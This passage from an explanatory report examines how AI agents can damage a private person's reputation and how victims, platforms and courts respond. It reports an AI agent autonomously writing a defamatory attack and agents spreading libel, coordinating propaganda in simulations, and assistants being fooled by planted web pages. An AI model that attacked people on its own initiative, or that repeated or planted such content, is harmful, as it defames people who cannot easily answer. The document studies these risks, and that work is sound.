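The experiments were also short. Clark and Lewandowsky collected ratings right after the video, and even the study of Pelosi and Buma covered only five days. A warning shown before a video may not help for long, since "false" tags shown before headlines did little good a week later. In three years, an employer might have forgotten the warning but still remember Petrie's face and something about missing money.

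### Labels on AI-written text

The agent's attack on Petrie was a written page, and nobody seems to have tested whether a label saying that AI wrote such an attack protects the target. Calling a video of a confession a deepfake means saying that the confession never happened, but readers who learn that AI wrote a page still don't know whether it is accurate, since AI systems write plenty of true things.

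Results on AI labels in general are mixed. Clark and Lewandowsky cite studies in which warnings had no significant effect on how persuasive people found political messages tailored to them, or on whether they followed moral advice from a language model. In another study they cite, labels made people believe AI-generated content less but barely changed how likely they said they were to engage with it. If the same happened with the page about Petrie, a label might make readers doubt it more but do little to stop them passing it on.

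An experiment that Spearing and colleagues describe had a more hopeful result. Participants read a misleading AI-written article. A warning that AI systems make mistakes did not by itself reduce the article's influence on their reasoning, but it made a later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the influence. Shambaugh's reply used roughly the same combination. For Petrie, the result suggests that saying "a machine wrote this" is worth doing if the invoice accompanies the statement. However, the experiment concerned reasoning, and an opinion of a person may be harder to repair.

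### The EU's labelling duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to put a machine-readable mark on AI-made images, video, audio and text. Deployers, the people and organisations that use these systems, must tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial, at the latest when they first see it.

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although marking by systems already on the market was delayed until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

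If Petrie's club were in Dublin, where the Act applies, the written page would probably not need a visible label. The duty for text covers only publications meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, and a quarrel over a membership fee hardly counts. A deepfake of her would be covered in principle. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), someone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. A former member seeking his own refund could therefore be exempt from the duty, if posting a video publicly still counts as personal. Platforms that only pass on other people's content aren't deployers either, although the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks.

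The provider's mark doesn't depend on the attacker's honesty, so it may be more useful to the victim. But it helps only if it survives editing and the platform checks for it and shows viewers the result. Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reports experts' concerns that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

Labels could even help an attacker who ignores the law. Spearing and colleagues cite research in which labelling some misleading items led people to assume the unlabelled ones were accurate, although other studies found that warnings reduced trust in everything. If viewers get used to labels on AI video, a clip of Petrie without one may look more genuine than it would today.

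The experiments suggest that even if everyone saw a label and most people believed it, Petrie would still be worse off than if nobody had made the video. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators should also consider removing or prohibiting harmful deepfakes. In June 2026, members of the European Parliament approved a ban on one kind of AI tool, "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of people (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Removing a fake confession wouldn't change the minds of club members who had already watched it, but it would keep Petrie's next employer from seeing it. Otherwise, he would have to see the label, believe it and then disregard the confession he had just heard.

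## The costs of attacking and of answering

Petrie spent a weekend disproving a page that an AI agent had written in minutes. Writers complained about this imbalance long before AI agents existed. In 1845, the economist Frédéric Bastiat wrote that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed long, dry dissertations to show it was incomplete. The best-known version comes from the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini. In January 2013, after watching a political talk show featuring Silvio Berlusconi, he wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes roughly ten times as much energy as producing it.

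In *Take the time and effort to correct misinformation*, Williamson (2016) told scientists about the principle and urged them to challenge online falsehoods anyway. Shambaugh used the principle on The Shamblog to explain why so many commenters had sided with the agent. He applied it to readers as well as targets, since checking every claim they read is far too much work for anyone.

### How big the gap is

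Brandolini's principle was an observation that he had not backed with measurements. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* notes that it is sometimes wrong and suggests the weaker claim that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create.

Nobody seems to have timed the writing and the checking of the same claims, but separate figures give a rough range. Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, cite an estimate that professionals take between 15 minutes and a day to check one claim. *Specious Sites* (2023) gives the time as hours. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, collected press reports on how fast staff wrote in Russian propaganda offices. One office expected 20 to 25 comments an hour and another expected five or six tweets an hour, so each item took about two to twelve minutes. On these figures,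 checking could take anywhere from slightly longer than writing to about 200 times as long. Brandolini's factor of ten is within that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

How much harder it is to answer an attack than to make one depends mostly on the claim. If the agent had written that the rowing club owns no boats, Petrie could have answered with a photograph. Answering the theft accusation took documents from other people, and she couldn't settle the claim about her insecurity however long she spent on it. She has an advantage over a professional fact-checker because she already knows what happened and roughly where the evidence is. But she has to do the work herself, without the staff a politician would have.

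### How much a reply can repair

The formula that gave a rough estimate for Community Notes can also show when this imbalance matters. With D for the initial damage, c for coverage and r for residual influence, it becomes:

Damage left = D × [(1 − c) + c × r]

Suppose forty people read the agent's page, and only the twelve on the club committee also read Petrie's reply, so coverage is 0.3. Suppose a quarter of the damage remains in each of those twelve, between the fifth that remained after the dog-kicking story and the two-fifths for the invented candidates. The total remaining is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 77.5 per cent of the original damage. These inputs, like the others in this example, are illustrative.

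A perfect reply, with r at zero, would still leave 70 per cent of the damage. If Petrie got the same imperfect reply to another twelve readers, coverage would double to 0.6, which would double the total repair and leave 55 per cent of the damage. Perfecting the reply would increase the repair by only a third, because her current reply already removes three-quarters of the damage in everyone who reads it.

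The formula counts every reader equally, which is unrealistic for a private individual. If the twelve committee members account for 60 per cent of what Petrie stands to lose, her effective coverage is already 0.6, even though most of the page's readers never saw her reply. A few phone calls to the right people may therefore do more than a post that hundreds of strangers read.

The formula also leaves out the harm a reply can do by telling people about the accusation for the first time. In this example, the reply undoes as much damage as the accusation does among nine readers. If the accusation does a twentieth as much damage with each person who first learns of it from the reply, 180 such people would cancel the benefit. Petrie runs little of this risk when she writes to the committee, whose members have all seen the page, but more when she posts on a public website.

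#### Five attacks or fifty

Petrie's time is also limited. Suppose that she can spare ten hours, that each rebuttal takes two, and that every attack does the same damage to a different set of readers. If there are five attacks, she can answer them all, which leaves 77.5 per cent of the damage. If there are fifty, she can still answer only five, and almost 98 per cent of the damage remains. Answering all fifty would take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

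This comparison is too pessimistic if the attacks repeat one another. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) recommends answering many repeats of a claim with a single article. Petrie could answer fifty copies of the theft story with one invoice and spend the other eight hours getting people to look at it. But an AI agent can also produce fifty different accusations, each of which would need its own evidence to answer.

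### What an attack costs in 2026

AI-written text was already cheap in 2023. Musser estimated that a short social media post cost a Russian influence operation $0.44 on average if a person wrote it, and between $0.0006 and $0.024 if a language model did. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) predicted that the cost per text would approach the cost of the electricity if propagandists used a public model or reused their own often enough. Musser thought most campaigns would still pay someone to review the posts, which would limit the savings to about 70 per cent. MJ Rathbun's operator says they did not read the attack on Shambaugh before publication, so an attacker can avoid the cost of review too.

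Researching and writing an attack on one person takes far more text than a short post. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tokens about its target and writes 10,000, most of them notes and plans. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, one of the most capable models, lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so the work would cost $1.20. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reports off-peak prices of 1 yuan and 4 yuan for a cheaper Chinese model, or $0.15 and $0.60 according to Yotta Labs (2026). At those rates, the same work would cost about two cents. The token counts are guesses, but ten times as many would still cost only $12 on the expensive model.

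If Petrie's time is worth $20 an hour, a two-hour rebuttal costs her $40. That is 33 times the cost of the attack at the higher price and about 1,900 times at the lower one, so the estimate of ten times looks too low, at least for someone who replies without AI.

An attacker has to pay for tokens and may also find that a model refuses the request. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack for someone using their own websites. But Musser found that monitoring by AI companies does little to raise propagandists' costs when the propagandists can use openly available models instead.

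Easier research may matter more than easier writing. A former member with a grudge would seldom have bothered to find out when Petrie left the housing charity, whereas the agent did so overnight. Her obscurity gives her some protection because there is less to find about her, but an agent can also invent details, as Shambaugh says MJ Rathbun did.

#### The human work that remains

Running agents still took a fair amount of human effort early in 2026. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that ran on OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun. The agents had email accounts and could talk to people and to one another. They often got stuck while setting themselves up, and most of their apparently independent actions involved a person who had noticed a failure or restarted a job. Models have improved, so these problems are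 probably less common now. In one of the eleven case studies, agents shared libellous material with other agents, which suggests that an accusation could spread without further work from whoever started it.

An attack may not even require a person to want it. By the operator's account, nobody asked MJ Rathbun to write about Shambaugh, so the attack took the operator no effort.

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh warned that one person with a hundred agents could harm thousands of people. When attacks are easy to produce, this seems a more likely result than fifty pages about one treasurer. Each target would have only one or two pages to answer and could do so in ten hours. But the targets would all need help from the same reporters, lawyers and fact-checkers. Reporters spread Shambaugh's reply partly because his case was unusual, and they are unlikely to do the same for each of thousands of targets.

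### Agents that work together

Agents can also attack one person from many accounts at once. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little supervision and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to detect because they posted similar messages at similar times.

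Schroeder and colleagues warn that a swarm could cheaply direct tailored abuse at politicians, journalists, academics or whistleblowers until they withdraw from public life. They say these harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. Most of these targets are more prominent than a club treasurer, but the cost would not prevent someone from using a swarm against her.

AI agents need little instruction to cooperate. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network of 50 AI agents. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other forty played ordinary users. When the operators were told only their goal, 82 per cent of their re-shares were of one another's posts. When they were also told who their teammates were, the share rose to 96 per cent. With regular planning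 sessions, it was 94 per cent, so identifying teammates worked about as well as having the agents plan together. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the researchers found consistent results with 500 agents.

The effect on the ordinary users was more modest. They re-shared each operator's post 0.75 times on average when the operators knew only their goal, and 1.19 times when the operators planned together. But they did not comment more often, and the operators' audience became no more diverse. The ordinary users were also AI agents, so the simulation can't show whether the campaign would have persuaded people.

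Much of what the operators achieved was to amplify one another. That would disappoint someone trying to win an election, but it could be enough to harm Petrie. An attacker who wants to influence her next employer needs several pages that seem to agree, but doesn't need anyone else to share them.

### What repetition does to readers

A reader might find ten pages more convincing than one because he keeps seeing the same claim, or because he thinks ten people are making it. The evidence for the first explanation is much better. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They usually explain it by saying that familiar statements are easier to process and that people take this ease as a sign of truth.

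O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase*, tested the two explanations separately. In their first experiment, 267 students watched a television scene of a bank robbery and then read three witness interviews containing some false details, such as the wrong name for the bank. A false detail appeared in either one interview or all three, and the interviews came from either one witness or three. When the students then chose between the true and false versions, they were right 56 per cent of the time if they had read the false detail once and 46 per cent if they had read it three times. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. Whether the details came from one witness or three made no detectable difference.

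The second experiment used filmed interviews with different actresses, so the students could hardly miss a change of witness. The number of witnesses again had no detectable effect. Repetition had an effect in only one of two comparisons. When the researchers pooled 19 results from 12 studies, they estimated the effect of repetition at 0.38 on a scale similar to d, which is between small and medium. They estimated the effect of the number of sources at −0.01, but from only eight results, all from their own work and one earlier paper.

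Some other studies suggest that the number of sources does matter. O'Donnell and colleagues review experiments in which people were more likely to go along with two or more witnesses than with one, but in most of these experiments, extra witnesses also meant extra repetitions. In another study, participants judging a crime were more likely to defer to the average decision of other mock jurors when the group was larger. But in six experiments by Weaver and colleagues, people seem to have mistaken a familiar opinion for a widely shared one. When they read an opinion several times from the same person, they thought the rest of the group was more likely to share it, even though that person's name was on every statement.

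If that is typical, an attacker gains little from inventing ten authors, because one author repeating himself could work about as well. But Petrie's next employer may be more careful than the students, who had no particular reason to count witnesses. Someone hiring a payroll clerk might well ask how many people have complained about her, and might also notice that all ten complaints appeared in the same week.

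These experiments tested memory for the details of a robbery, so they are only indirect evidence about opinions of a person. Most of the studies also stopped at two or three repetitions, and O'Donnell and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effect then keeps growing, levels off or eventually reverses. Regardless, repetition also hurts Petrie by making corrections less effective. Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis found that corrections work less well on people who have encountered a claim several times, so repetition raises r as well as D in the formula.

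### Whether attention is the real limit

Extra text does no harm if nobody reads it. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that during Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They reply that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI could remove the limits of cost and speed its human staff faced. But cheaper writing doesn't give people more time to read. Musser also notes that operators may spend more on fake accounts and finding channels than on writing.

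This is a good argument about elections, where a propagandist has to reach large numbers of people who weren't looking for the message. It is much weaker in Petrie's case, because an employer who searches for her name is looking for this kind of information, and there is little else about her online to distract him. Even if only five people read the agent's page next year, it could still harm her if one of them is deciding whether to hire her.

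An employer may read only two or three search results, so the fiftieth attack page adds almost no harm. But extra pages can still make Petrie's reply harder to find. Suppose the employer opens three results at random. He has a 60 per cent chance of opening her reply if it appears with four attack pages, but a 30 per cent chance if it appears with nine. With r still at 0.25, the expected damage left rises from 55 to 77.5 per cent.

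Real search engines don't order results at random, and the club's website might well come first. An employer who asks an AI assistant may not see a list at all, and a single page could be enough to change the answer. Either way, the attention argument gives Petrie some reassurance about the fiftieth page but very little about the first.

### Cheaper replies

Petrie can use AI as well. Fan and colleagues gave people checking claims an AI-generated briefing that split each claim into questions and answered them from the web. Volunteers finished about 20 per cent faster than with a search bar alone and were slightly more accurate. At that speed, Petrie could answer six of the fifty attacks in the example instead of five, but about 97 per cent of the damage would remain.

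AI systems are far better now than in 2020, so suppose an assistant cuts each rebuttal from two hours to twelve minutes. Petrie could then answer all fifty attacks in her ten hours, and the remaining damage would fall to 77.5 per cent. That would be a large improvement, but working even faster wouldn't reduce the damage further, because only three in ten readers would see each reply. This calculation doesn't address whether AI-written corrections persuade people as well as human ones.

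Twelve minutes is also optimistic for accusations that need new evidence. An assistant can draft a reply in seconds, but it can't make the boatbuilder look for an invoice or the housing charity confirm when Petrie handed in her notice. It would help most with repeated accusations, where it could find new copies of the theft story so that Petrie could send the same invoice to each website. Researchers have built similar tools for professionals, such as the system in *Specious Sites*, which can flag false stories to fact-checkers long before the stories peak.

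Speed matters less to Petrie than to those fact-checkers. On average, a claim has already received 35 per cent of its attention by the time the first fact-check appears, according to *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021). Few of the people who saw the claim by then are likely to come back for the correction. But most of the employers who will ever search for Petrie haven't done so yet, so a reply two days late will still be in time for them. The reply has to stay easy to find for years, which depends partly on search engines she doesn't control.

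Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons why helpful swarms would not simply cancel out hostile ones. Social media tends to reward outrage and fear, and honest people can't use deception or impersonation. Outrage matters less when an employer is searching for a name, because he may prefer a dull page with an invoice to an exciting one without evidence. But the limit on deception still applies. An attacker can post under fifty names, but if Petrie invents supporters and somebody finds out, she will look dishonest about the very thing she needs people to believe.

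### If readers stop believing accusations

Readers may learn to discount accusations if false ones become common enough. Schroeder and colleagues note that people are already growing more sceptical of unverified content, and O’Donnell and colleagues cite evidence that seeing too many false details can make people more resistant to them.

An example with invented numbers shows how far such scepticism would be justified. Suppose one treasurer in a hundred steals, and half of the thieves are accused online. Suppose also that one innocent treasurer in a thousand was accused before AI agents, and that one in ten is accused once the agents make attacks easier.

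| | Few false accusations | Many false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent treasurers who face an accusation | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that an accused treasurer is a thief | 83% | 5% |
| Chance that any other treasurer is a thief | 0.5% | 0.6% |

An accusation that used to be strong evidence of theft becomes weak evidence, which helps Petrie. But even in the right-hand column, an accused treasurer is about nine times as likely to be a thief as one nobody has accused. An employer with two otherwise equal candidates would still have a reason to choose the one who hasn't been accused, unless innocent treasurers were accused as often as guilty ones.

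Employers would also need to know how common false accusations have become, which they can't learn from one page about one applicant. Agents' early targets may suffer the full damage before readers adjust. Strongly prejudiced readers may never adjust, since they can keep believing the accusations that suit them.

Scepticism could also make Petrie's reply less convincing. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if AI-written posts fill social media, users and ranking systems may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. That would help a senator's denial, but Petrie has none of these, and a suspicious reader might assume a machine wrote her reply too. She would need documents and people who know her to back it up.

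General disbelief would be hardest on people whose accusations are true. In the example, if a club member really has caught the treasurer stealing, her accusation alone would now imply a 5 per cent chance of guilt instead of 83. If she has the bank records, she can still prove the theft. Someone whose manager harassed them without witnesses may have no such evidence and would lose much more. The manager could also say that an AI agent had made up the complaint.

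## False claims in search results and AI answers

Petrie's next employer may ask an AI assistant about her and read only its answer, without opening the agent's page or the club's website. If the answer covers both the accusation and the invoice, she is better off than if the employer had opened one search result at random, but her reply doesn't help her if the answer covers only the accusation.

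### How an assistant answers a question about a person

An AI assistant can draw on two sources. One is its training data, the collection of text on which its language model was trained to predict what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model rather than storing the text as a searchable archive, and a fact that appears in thousands of documents affects those numbers much more than one that appears once. A model will therefore contain a lot of information about a senator and probably none about Petrie.

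When a model has no relevant information, it may indicate this or generate a plausible but false answer. The latter seems to have happened to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT described as the killer of two of his sons. The answer mixed the invented murders with real details, including his home town.

The other source is the web. Many assistants turn a question into a search query, fetch a few of the highest-ranked pages and write an answer from them. A false page about a senator competes with thousands of others, but a search for Petrie might return only the agent's page, the club's list of officers and some pages about other people called Joan Petrie. Researchers call a search term with so little reliable material a data void. The agent's page has her name in its title and is the only one that describes her character, which an employer wants to know about.

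For Petrie, the web is probably a more dangerous source than training data, because a single new page can change an answer overnight but will have little effect in training. The web is also easier to correct, since an answer built from fetched pages can improve as soon as the pages do.

### One invented article

In February 2026, BBC reporter Germain tested how little false material it takes to mislead an AI assistant. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he describes spending 20 minutes on an article for his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. He listed some invented reporters below himself, along with some real ones who had given permission.

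Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above Google's search results) were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while such warnings seemed to become rarer. He asked several times and had other people ask too, so the result did not depend on a single answer.

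An attack on Petrie may be harder than Germain's test, because his claim was harmless and an assistant may be more careful with an accusation of theft against a named person. Germain did not test that. But his trick worked largely because no other page answered the question, and almost no other page would answer a question about Petrie.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation in China into services that posted many articles online promoting a smart wristband that did not exist. Several AI assistants later recommended the wristband as a top choice.

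Readers are unlikely to notice where such an answer comes from. Gemini did not name Germain's website as its source. Even when an assistant supplies a link, few people seem to follow it, Germain told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. An employer who saw the agent's page might notice that it was an anonymous blog with one post, but an assistant's summary of the accusation leaves out those warning signs.

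#### What the companies changed

Google and OpenAI told Germain they were already working on the problem. Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, although Google says this only clarifies rules it already enforced. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites a Cornell Tech paper on why such a rule is hard to enforce at the source.

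Google also updated its spam filters more often in 2026 because of the amount of new content, and it uses AI to find spam (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*). In an interview in late October, Google's John Mueller advised website owners against low-effort tactics for ranking well in AI answers, saying that Google's systems would eventually catch up with them (Schwartz, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). The word "eventually" suggests that some of these tactics still worked eight months after Germain's test. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on the newest assistants, so it is hard to say how often it would succeed now.

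Better filters may not help Petrie much. They mostly target pages published, often in large numbers, to attract traffic. A single angry page with accurate employment dates looks more like a genuine complaint, and a filter strict enough to remove it might also remove a true complaint from a club whose treasurer stole from it.

### When the correction is online too

After the BBC published Germain's account, both his false ranking and a major news organisation's explanation of it were online. An anonymous reader posted an answer from Grok in a comment dated 25 February under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). The answer named Germain as the champion but described him as self-proclaimed, his article as deliberately fake and the championship as nonexistent.

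Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published an article that put herself first, but the assistant she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. Germain told Pierre-Louis that this was probably because more pages now mentioned his claim, including the BBC article that called it untrue. If he is right, debunking a false claim can strengthen it by making it more prominent. During the same interview, Pierre-Louis searched for another of Germain's inventions, a list of traffic officers famous for hula-hooping, and Google's AI Overview described two of the imaginary officers as real.

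These anecdotes involve different assistants on different days, and they show only that a correction sometimes gets through.

#### A controlled test with groups of agents

Yu and colleagues used a simulated web to measure the effect of corrections. They wrote 540 false claims, each stating that an invented thing belonged to a larger category. None of the 1,618 background pages mentioned the invented names, so each name started with no record, much as Petrie's does.

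In the main trials, one AI agent promoted a claim and published articles supporting it. Five others were told only to assess it. In each of ten rounds, these five searched for the claim, saw the top three results, read messages from other agents and updated their private notes. They then reported whether they accepted the claim, rejected it or were uncertain. An agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could then find.

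When the researchers only asked the models about the claims, no model accepted more than 9.1 per cent of them. After ten rounds, the average acceptance rate was 35 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 40 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 50 per cent for GPT-5.5, 88 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 94.5 per cent for Qwen3-32B, an open model. Larger models were not consistently harder to mislead. Plausible claims spread most easily, but 82 per cent of agents running on Qwen models accepted even impossible ones.

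Removing the agent that promoted the claims had little effect while its articles stayed online. In trials with two smaller models, the researchers withdrew the agent halfway through, and acceptance over the remaining rounds changed by less than one percentage point. Shutting down an agent, as MJ Rathbun's operator apparently did, prevents further attacks but leaves the existing one available to any assistant that searches for it.

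The researchers then compared four ways of reducing acceptance.

| What the researchers added | Agents accepting the false claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.4% |
| A reminder to think independently, from the start | 79.7% |
| Labels marking the background pages as official, from the start | 83.4% |
| Articles refuting the claim, from round six | 57.1% |
| A correction sent to every agent, from round six | 27.8% |

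Refuting articles reduced acceptance of the false claims by about a third, and the direct correction reduced it by about two-thirds. Much of the difference may be because an article helps only when it turns up in a search, whereas the direct correction reached every agent. The direct correction also came from the platform, which may have made it more convincing. Petrie can publish a refuting article, but she cannot send a message to every AI assistant.

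The percentages themselves may not apply to her case. The study tested claims about things, and models may treat accusations against people differently. The figures in the table also appear to come from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

Nobody seems to have tested Petrie's question of what an assistant tells an employer when one page accuses an unknown person and another disproves the accusation. Even an assistant that fairly reports both pages will tell some employers about an accusation they would never have found, and the experiments with invented candidates suggest that the refutation would not undo all the damage.

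### What a model keeps after retraining

The agent's page could also end up in a future model's training data. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studied what models learn from false text, using Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

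The researchers trained copies of a model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked them for summaries and briefings about the fires. Copies trained on the false posts presented arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for the corrected posts and 1 for neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number as 183, while others gave different numbers, such as 13 or 133.

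The researchers changed the number and the wording separately to find out what had taught the models the false story. When the text gave the correct figure of 24 but used the phrase "arrests for arson", 58 per cent of answers still asserted arson arrests. None did when the figure was inflated but the wording about charges was accurate. A model trained on the agent's page might likewise omit the £4,000 but still say that Petrie left jobs when money went missing. Anyone checking its answers only for the false figure would miss that claim.

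A second experiment tested whether a false belief affects later decisions. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about the capital of each of several countries, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 96 to 100 per cent of cases. In a game, they then answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used their answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for models trained on true statements.

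Correcting the models' answers to direct questions did not always correct their decisions in the game. In one version, the researchers trained models on false statements in place of the true ones, then retrained them on the truth. The models then chose the right capital at least 96 per cent of the time when asked directly, but produced the right city in the game only 10.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4 per cent in the game after the same retraining. The models that had seen them rarely gave the false capitals in the game; their answers had become almost random. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, which is closer to Petrie's situation, accuracy after correction fell only from 88.8 to 82.7 per cent.

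A single web page gives a model far less exposure to a claim than 1,000 repetitions, and the correction results come from three runs on one model. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt a company that tests its fix by asking the model one direct question. An assistant might correctly answer that Petrie stole nothing and still rank her lower on a shortlist, though nobody has tested this with people.

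### Removing the page, the result or the answer

Petrie can also try to have the accusation removed. She has several places to apply, and each controls a different part of the record.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The host or platform deletes the page | The original and, after a while, answers based on it | Copies on other sites, and the memories of people who read it |
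| A search engine delists the page | The link in results for her name | The page, and results for other searches, such as the club's name |
| An AI company blocks the statement | The statement in that company's answers | The page, search results and other companies' answers |
| A data-protection authority upholds a complaint | Whatever it orders the company to correct or erase | Pages and services outside the order |

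Deleting the page is the most effective remedy, but the host may have little reason to delete it. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

In 2014, in a case involving Google Spain, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can ask a search engine to delist certain links, which means removing them from results for their names. In 2022 it added that the search engine must do so when the person proves that more than a minor part of the page is manifestly inaccurate, even if they haven't first won a case against the website. Petrie is unusually well placed to use this rule because her invoice disproves the main accusation. She could get the link removed even though she can't disprove the page's misleading remark about the audit or its guess about her insecurity. But the Court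 has also ruled that EU law does not require a search engine to delist worldwide, and an assistant that uses a different search engine may still find the page.

Anyone can ask OpenAI to remove personal information from ChatGPT's answers, with or without an account. They have to explain what is inaccurate and prove their identity, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese guide to disputes over AI answers. OpenAI decides case by case. An approved request doesn't remove the claim from other websites or search engines, so it works best when ChatGPT is the only source.

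ChatGPT said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison over a bribery scandal that he had actually exposed. After his lawyers complained, OpenAI corrected newer versions, while an older one returned an error message when asked about him. Blocking a name stops an assistant from repeating a false claim, but it also keeps accurate information from users, and an employer might wonder why the assistant refuses to discuss a payroll clerk.

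Holmen's complaint relies on the rule in EU data-protection law that personal data must be accurate. The digital rights group noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust its model. By then, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when asked about individuals, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb argued that the false information could still be inside the model, and the experiments on retraining make this more plausible.

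Searching the web helped Holmen because the web contained no such accusation against him. It would hurt Petrie by leading the assistant to the agent's page.

### Suing over an AI answer

The U.S. Supreme Court made its remark in *Gertz* that rebuttal seldom suffices while explaining why defamation law exists. The Court also allowed states to set an easier test for private individuals than for public figures. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. A private individual may need to prove only negligence, but then has to show actual harm to collect damages. That could be difficult for Petrie, because an employer who chooses someone else without saying why leaves her with no evidence.

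Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI over a false summary by ChatGPT. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it said that Walters was the treasurer of a gun-rights group and was accused of embezzling its money. He had never been its treasurer, and the lawsuit did not accuse him of embezzlement. According to 報新聞, the court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the summary, a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact, and Walters had failed to prove negligence or harm.

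The journalist was working from the lawsuit itself and could check the summary against it. An employer who asked an AI about Petrie would have nothing to compare the answer with, so a court might be less willing to assume that the employer would doubt it.

Later cases have gone further, although American courts have so far ruled mainly on whether they can continue. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google, alleging that its AI systems' answers included false accusations of sexual assault. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case, as Leonard (2026) reports in *Google Ordered to Defend Robby Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*. The judge called it "a new frontier for defamation law" but said ordinary precedents were enough to decide the early stages. She did not rule on whether Google was liable.

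Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview containing a claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. In a letter sent with the lawsuit, the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back because Google had acted too late. 報新聞 had found no ruling on the substance by 15 November. No court had awarded damages against an AI company in any of the five disputes it examined. Starbuck had settled an earlier suit against Meta, and Hood never sued, mainly because of the cost.

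A court in Munich, Germany, held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the summaries linked two local publishers to scams. Google is contesting the decision.

James Keene's lawsuit bears most directly on corrections because he says Google's errors continued after he reported them. Keene is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google's answers described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained within days and says Google apologised privately. He alleges that in June 2026 an AI Overview again described him as sentenced to life in prison, and that in September another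 called him a former drug "kingpin". A judge has allowed part of the case to proceed, but Keene has not yet proved his allegations.

#### Claims a chatbot invents and attacks it repeats

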